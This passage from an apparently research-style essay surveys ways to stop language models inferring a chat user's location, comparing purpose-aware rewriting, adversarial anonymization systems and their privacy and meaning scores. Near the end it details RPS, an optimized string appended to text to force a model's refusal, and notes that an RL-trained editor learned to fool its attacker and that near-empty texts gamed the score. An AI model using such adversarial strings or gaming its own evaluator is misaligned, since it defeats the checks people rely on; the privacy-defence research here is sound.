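A warning can correctly identify a location and still be useless if the assistant needs that location to answer. Suppose one user asks which pharmacy near the Moda pier in Kadıköy is open tonight. Another asks the assistant to correct the grammar in a complaint to the tram company. The letter says that the number 12 tram has been squealing under the writer's bedroom window since March. Both messages disclose a location. The assistant needs the location to find a pharmacy, but it can correct the letter without knowing which tram it is about.

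The letter still has to name the line so that the tram company can act on the complaint, but the chatbot doesn't need to know the line to correct the letter. A tool could replace "number 12" with a placeholder before sending the letter to the chatbot and put the number back in the corrected version, as Rescriber does with names. This wouldn't work if the user also asked which noise limits apply to that line.

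Zhou and colleagues distinguish details that are more exact than the task requires from details that have nothing to do with it. They point out that the excess often comes from pasted text, where users don't notice it or can't be bothered to remove it. Applied to location, the distinction suggests different responses to different requests:

| Request | What the assistant needs | What a tool could do |
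|---|---|---|
| Find an open pharmacy near the Moda pier | The neighbourhood | Stay silent |
| Plan a day in New York, starting from a full home address | The city and perhaps the area | Suggest naming the area instead |
| Correct a complaint about the number 12 tram | No location | Swap in a placeholder and restore the number afterwards |
| Apologise to a manager because fog has stopped the ferries | A reason for being late | Suggest a more general reason |

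A tool that warned about all four would give some correct warnings that weren't useful, because the assistant needed the location. If that were true of half of the disclosing messages, again only for illustration, about 17 of the 166 warnings in the earlier calculation, or one in ten, would be useful.

A fixed list of sensitive details isn't enough, because the same detail may be fine to share with a close friend, risky to tell a manager, and unnecessary when dealing with a landlord. *Say Something Else* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that write on a user's behalf. A location warning tool would also have to work out what the message is for.

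Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, built a rewriting system that tries to do so. It works in four steps:

1. A language model identifies the purposes of the text, such as expressing oneself or sharing information.
2. For each private attribute, the system lists the clues that together give it away, and marks which of them serve the purpose.
3. It sets a limit on how much the text may reveal about each attribute, given the purpose and the setting.
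4. It removes or weakens the clues that don't serve the purpose, and keeps the rest or makes them more general.

On synthetic Reddit-style conversations, this reduced the share of locations that a language model guessed correctly from 59% to 10%, and the rewritten texts scored 0.96 out of 1 for preserving the meaning. A method that hides every attribute regardless of purpose left 16% of locations exposed and scored 0.83. On SynthPAI, the collection of comments by invented people, Shen and colleagues' system again kept more of the meaning (0.98 against 0.85), but a model could still guess 14% of the locations, compared with none for the other method.

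Keeping what the purpose requires can therefore leave a location exposed, which is sometimes what a chat user wants. But the purposes in this system are social and suited to online comments. Shen and colleagues deliberately excluded the task-oriented purposes that a chatbot deals with. To handle a request about pharmacies, the tool would need to recognise the task and know what information it requires.

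Another approach is to test which details the assistant needs. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a search that starts with the most heavily censored version of a prompt and tries alternatives until it finds the least disclosure that still gives a useful answer. Stronger models needed less disclosure. Whether a street name is necessary therefore depends partly on the model, and a rule based on what an older model needed would probably allow too much disclosure.

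### Earlier messages and where to check them

The harbour, the tram and the lecture in the earlier example were each harmless alone, but together they fit only one town. To catch this, a detector needs a record of what the user has already sent. Either the user's device or the provider has to store that record.

| | Detector on the user's device | Detector at the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the draft | Nobody, until the user sends it | The provider, before any warning |
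| Earlier messages | Those the tool has saved on this device | All the chats the provider stores |
| Other sources of location | Can use the phone's own position | Knows the internet address and the assistant's memory |
| Size of the model | What the device can run | As large as the provider will pay for |
| Main new risk | A second record of the user's movements | The user has to trust the company that receives the location |

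A check that runs on the provider's servers comes too late to hide anything from the provider. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a "privacy paradox" for people who want to anonymise a text before giving it to others, because they must hand over the raw text to get help protecting it. The paradox is worse for chat users, since the company running the check may be the reader they are worried about.

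The provider could still do some things that a browser extension can't. It knows whether the assistant has already stored the user's city, so it could skip a warning that would achieve nothing. It could also keep a location out of search queries, or delete it from the stored chat once the assistant has answered. That would protect users from search companies, courts and leaks, if the provider does what it promises.

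A detector on the device can warn the user before anyone else sees the message. If the user lets it read the phone's position, it can also check its guess against that position, as Tagvisor did for Instagram hashtags, and skip the warning when the guess is wrong. This works for guesses about where the user is, but the user would have to tell the detector where they live before it could check guesses about residence.

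The drawback is that a record of every location cue a person has typed in the past year would reveal more than the chats it came from, and be quicker to read. A tool could reduce this risk by saving short notes such as "harbour town" instead of whole messages, and by deleting old notes about whereabouts, though it would have to keep those about residence. The record would also have gaps if the user chats on both a phone and a laptop, unless the tool copied it between them, but copying would add another place it could leak from.

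Smaller models are less of an obstacle than they were. In 2024, Rescriber's local model missed far more than GPT-4o did, but newer small models are probably better. Duan and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters. When compressed, these need only about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have. Speed is a bigger problem, particularly if the tool also has to rewrite the message.

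### Editing until the guess fails

It probably should rewrite it, because people who knew which attribute to hide succeeded only 28% of the time when they edited the text themselves. The main technique is adversarial anonymization, in which one language model plays an attacker and another edits the text to defeat it. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, introduced it in this form:

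1. The first model reads the text and guesses private attributes such as location, explaining which words led to each guess.
2. The second model gets the guesses and the explanations, and removes those words or makes them more general.
3. The first model tries again, seeing only the new version.
4. The process repeats until the first model can't guess any of the attributes, or until it reaches a set number of rounds.

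In an invented run on the message about fog and ferries, the attacker first guesses Istanbul from "the Asian side", and the editor changes it to "the other side". In the second round, the attacker suggests a harbour city with commuter ferries, perhaps still Istanbul, and the editor changes the sentence to "My transport has been cancelled because of the weather, so I will miss the ten o'clock meeting." In the third, the attacker has no good guess and the process stops. The edited message keeps the excuse, which the user would have lost by deleting the sentence. The user can put the ferries back before sending the apology to the manager.

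The attacker's explanations make the edits more effective. When Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 edit the texts without this feedback, five rounds hid less than two rounds with it. The method's measure of success is also stricter than counting deleted words. If someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now, deleting one of these clues removes half of the evidence, but the other clue still reveals their age.

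Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 real Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as attacker, editor and final judge of what a reader could still infer. For comparison, they used the Microsoft tool that replaces names and places with asterisks. The share of locations that GPT-4 could still infer depended heavily on the level of detail:

| Version of the text | Country | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|
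| Microsoft tool | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
| One round of adversarial anonymization | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Two rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

Three rounds of editing hid almost every city but left nearly half of the countries identifiable. References to a city tend to be specific, so the editor can find and remove them, whereas clues to a country, such as spelling, prices and school systems, are spread throughout a text. This pattern is fairly convenient for chat, since the provider usually knows the country from the internet address anyway. However, the test covered where people lived, not where they were when they wrote.

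The rewritten comments lost a moderate amount of meaning. Fifty people rated how well they preserved the original meaning, and the average score was 0.79 out of 1 after one round and 0.67 after three. The Microsoft tool's versions scored 0.47. Most raters would have been willing to post even the three-round versions. Each round with GPT-4 cost less than four US cents per comment, but it also sent the unprotected comment to OpenAI.

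### Rewriting on the user's own device

Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a small model to anonymize text entirely locally. Their system, SEAL, learns from SynthPAI, a set of comments by invented people, so its training exposes nobody's messages. GPT-4o first rewrote these comments in several rounds, guessing attributes and rating each version as it went. From these records, a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters learned to rewrite a text, guess what it reveals and judge how well it keeps the meaning. A second stage of training taught it to prefer rewrites that hid more without losing quality. In use, the same small model alternates between editing and checking its own edits.

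Kim and colleagues tested it on two sets of comments by people who weren't in the training data. In the harder set, the comments reveal personal facts through context rather than particular words, and locations are easy for GPT-4 to guess and difficult for an editor to hide. The location columns show how often GPT-4 guessed correctly, with half marks for a near miss. The meaning columns show GPT-4's rating of how closely the meaning matches the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

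| Version of the text | Location, main set | Meaning, main set | Location, harder set | Meaning, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3% | 1.00 | 89.1% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft tool | 39.6% | 0.93 | 80.6% | 0.93 |
| Adversarial anonymization with GPT-4o | 7.0% | 0.86 | 30.5% | 0.83 |
| SEAL, one round | 6.7% | 0.83 | 39.6% | 0.82 |
| SEAL, two rounds | 5.2% | 0.74 | 28.7% | 0.78 |
| SEAL, three rounds | 0.7% | 0.67 | 25.9% | 0.74 |

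The harder set is closer to what a warning about implicit cues would face, and three rounds failed to hide a quarter of its locations. On the main set, going from one round to three hid another 6% of locations but lowered the score for meaning from 0.83 to 0.67. A single round, with the option of another, looks like the better default.

An editor trained against an attacker can also learn to fool that attacker without removing the revealing clue. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) replaced SEAL's second stage with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successful rewrites. When they penalised only the attacker's correct guesses, the model kept the clue and reworded it just enough to mislead that attacker, but a stronger one could still recover the fact. Penalising every confident guess, right or wrong, worked better because it pushed the model to delete the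 clue. They also had to set a minimum length, because an almost empty text reveals nothing and scored well. The finished model runs on the device, and they report that it balances privacy and meaning better than SEAL, at about 1% of the cost of using GPT-4o.

Small models can also have the opposite fault and treat too many details as clues. Duan and colleagues found that an eight-billion-parameter model, used as both attacker and editor without special training, removed almost all of the context. One comment said that Dublin flats aren't known for their lush gardens and asked for tips on growing plants on a windowsill. The model's version asked only for tips on growing plants.

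Their system, RLAA, adds an "arbitrator" between the attacker and the editor, which checks each of the attacker's claims against the text and rates it high, medium, low or invalid. The editor acts only on the better-supported claims, and the process stops when none are left. In the Dublin comment, RLAA changed "Dublin flats" to "apartments" and kept the gardens and the windowsill. On synthetic conversations, the score for meaning rose from 3.5 to 7.1 out of 10, while the share of attributes that another model could guess rose only from 19.5% to 21.3%, compared with 44.4% before any editing. These figures combine location with seven other attributes.

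Duan and colleagues also tested SEAL and report that it ruined the texts, with an overall quality score of 0.46 out of 1. Kim and colleagues had measured 0.86 after three rounds, using different data and a different judging model. Duan's table gives SEAL high marks for meaning and very low ones for readability, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found, so the two columns may have been swapped. A swap wouldn't change the average, so the difference in overall scores remains unexplained.

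The arbitrator could serve as a filter for false alarms in a warning tool. Human annotators checked 200 of its decisions. With Llama 3, it let through 95% of the real leaks and 19% of the imaginary ones, and 58% of the claims it let through were real. That precision also depends on the share of claims that were real to begin with, which was about 22% in this sample. If the share had been 3.8%, the same error rates would give a precision of 16%. The arbitrator's ratings are more useful. In a separate sample, 90% of the claims it rated "high" were real, compared with 37% for "medium" and 20% for "low". A chat tool could interrupt the user only for claims rated "high" and show the others when the user asks for a check.

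A location warning for chat would also have to be much faster than RLAA. On a powerful graphics card, RLAA averaged 22 seconds per text when hiding one health condition in at most three rounds, and 197 seconds when hiding eight attributes in at most ten. Duan and colleagues consider this acceptable for preparing documents in advance. Few people would wait that long to send a chat message, though a tool that looked only for location could probably take less time.

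None of these scores measures the effect on the assistant's answer, because they compare a rewritten comment only with the original. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) recommends comparing the answer a user finally gets with the answer to the unedited request. A rewrite that turned "near the Moda pier" into "near the waterfront" might score well for meaning but fail this test. Most of the scores also come from language models acting as judges, and *Operationalizing Data Minimization* found gaps in that method.

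### Making the attacker's model refuse

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, combine rewriting with a different kind of defence. The rewriting part, TRACE, is a form of adversarial anonymization that gives the editor more information. It uses a model's attention weights, which indicate how much each word influences the next step, to identify the most revealing words, and it has the attacker write out its reasoning step by step.

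The other part, RPS, leaves the text alone and adds a string of characters to it. The string is meant to make a model that tries to profile the writer reply with something like "I cannot answer that." RPS finds it by trial and error. It replaces a few pieces of the string at random, keeps the change if a refusal becomes more likely, and repeats this up to 10,000 times. The score it tries to raise is:

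*J* = log P("I") + β × log P("cannot" or "apologize", given "I")

P("I") is the probability that the model's reply begins with "I", and the second term is the probability that a word of refusal comes next. The weight β, which Yan and colleagues set to 5, makes the second word count for more. Checking two words is much quicker than generating a whole reply for every attempt.

TRACE reduced the share of locations that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 guessed correctly from 73.6% to 6.9%, and RPS reduced it to zero. TRACE's rewrites scored between 81% and 87% for overall quality, depending on which model did the editing. RPS kept about 98% similarity to the original on a separate measure, as expected, because it only adds to the text.

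RPS needs access to the probabilities inside the model, so Yan and colleagues could use it only on open models. An attacker can also remove the string. When GPT-4o cleaned up suspicious text first, Llama 3.1's accuracy across all attributes rose from zero to 34%, compared with 57% for undefended text. Cutting off the end of the text raised the accuracy of Llama 2's smallest version from 2% to 27%, but barely raised Llama 3.1's.

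A more basic difficulty is that Yan and colleagues designed RPS to protect text posted online from models that might profile the writer, whereas a chat user wants the model to read the message and help. They tested the string on prompts that ask a model to profile a writer, not on ordinary requests, so it might also spoil the answer. RPS also leaves every cue in place, so a lawyer or researcher who later read the message about the ferries could still work out that its writer was in Istanbul. TRACE does remove cues, but it used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o as the editor, which means sending the original message to OpenAI first.
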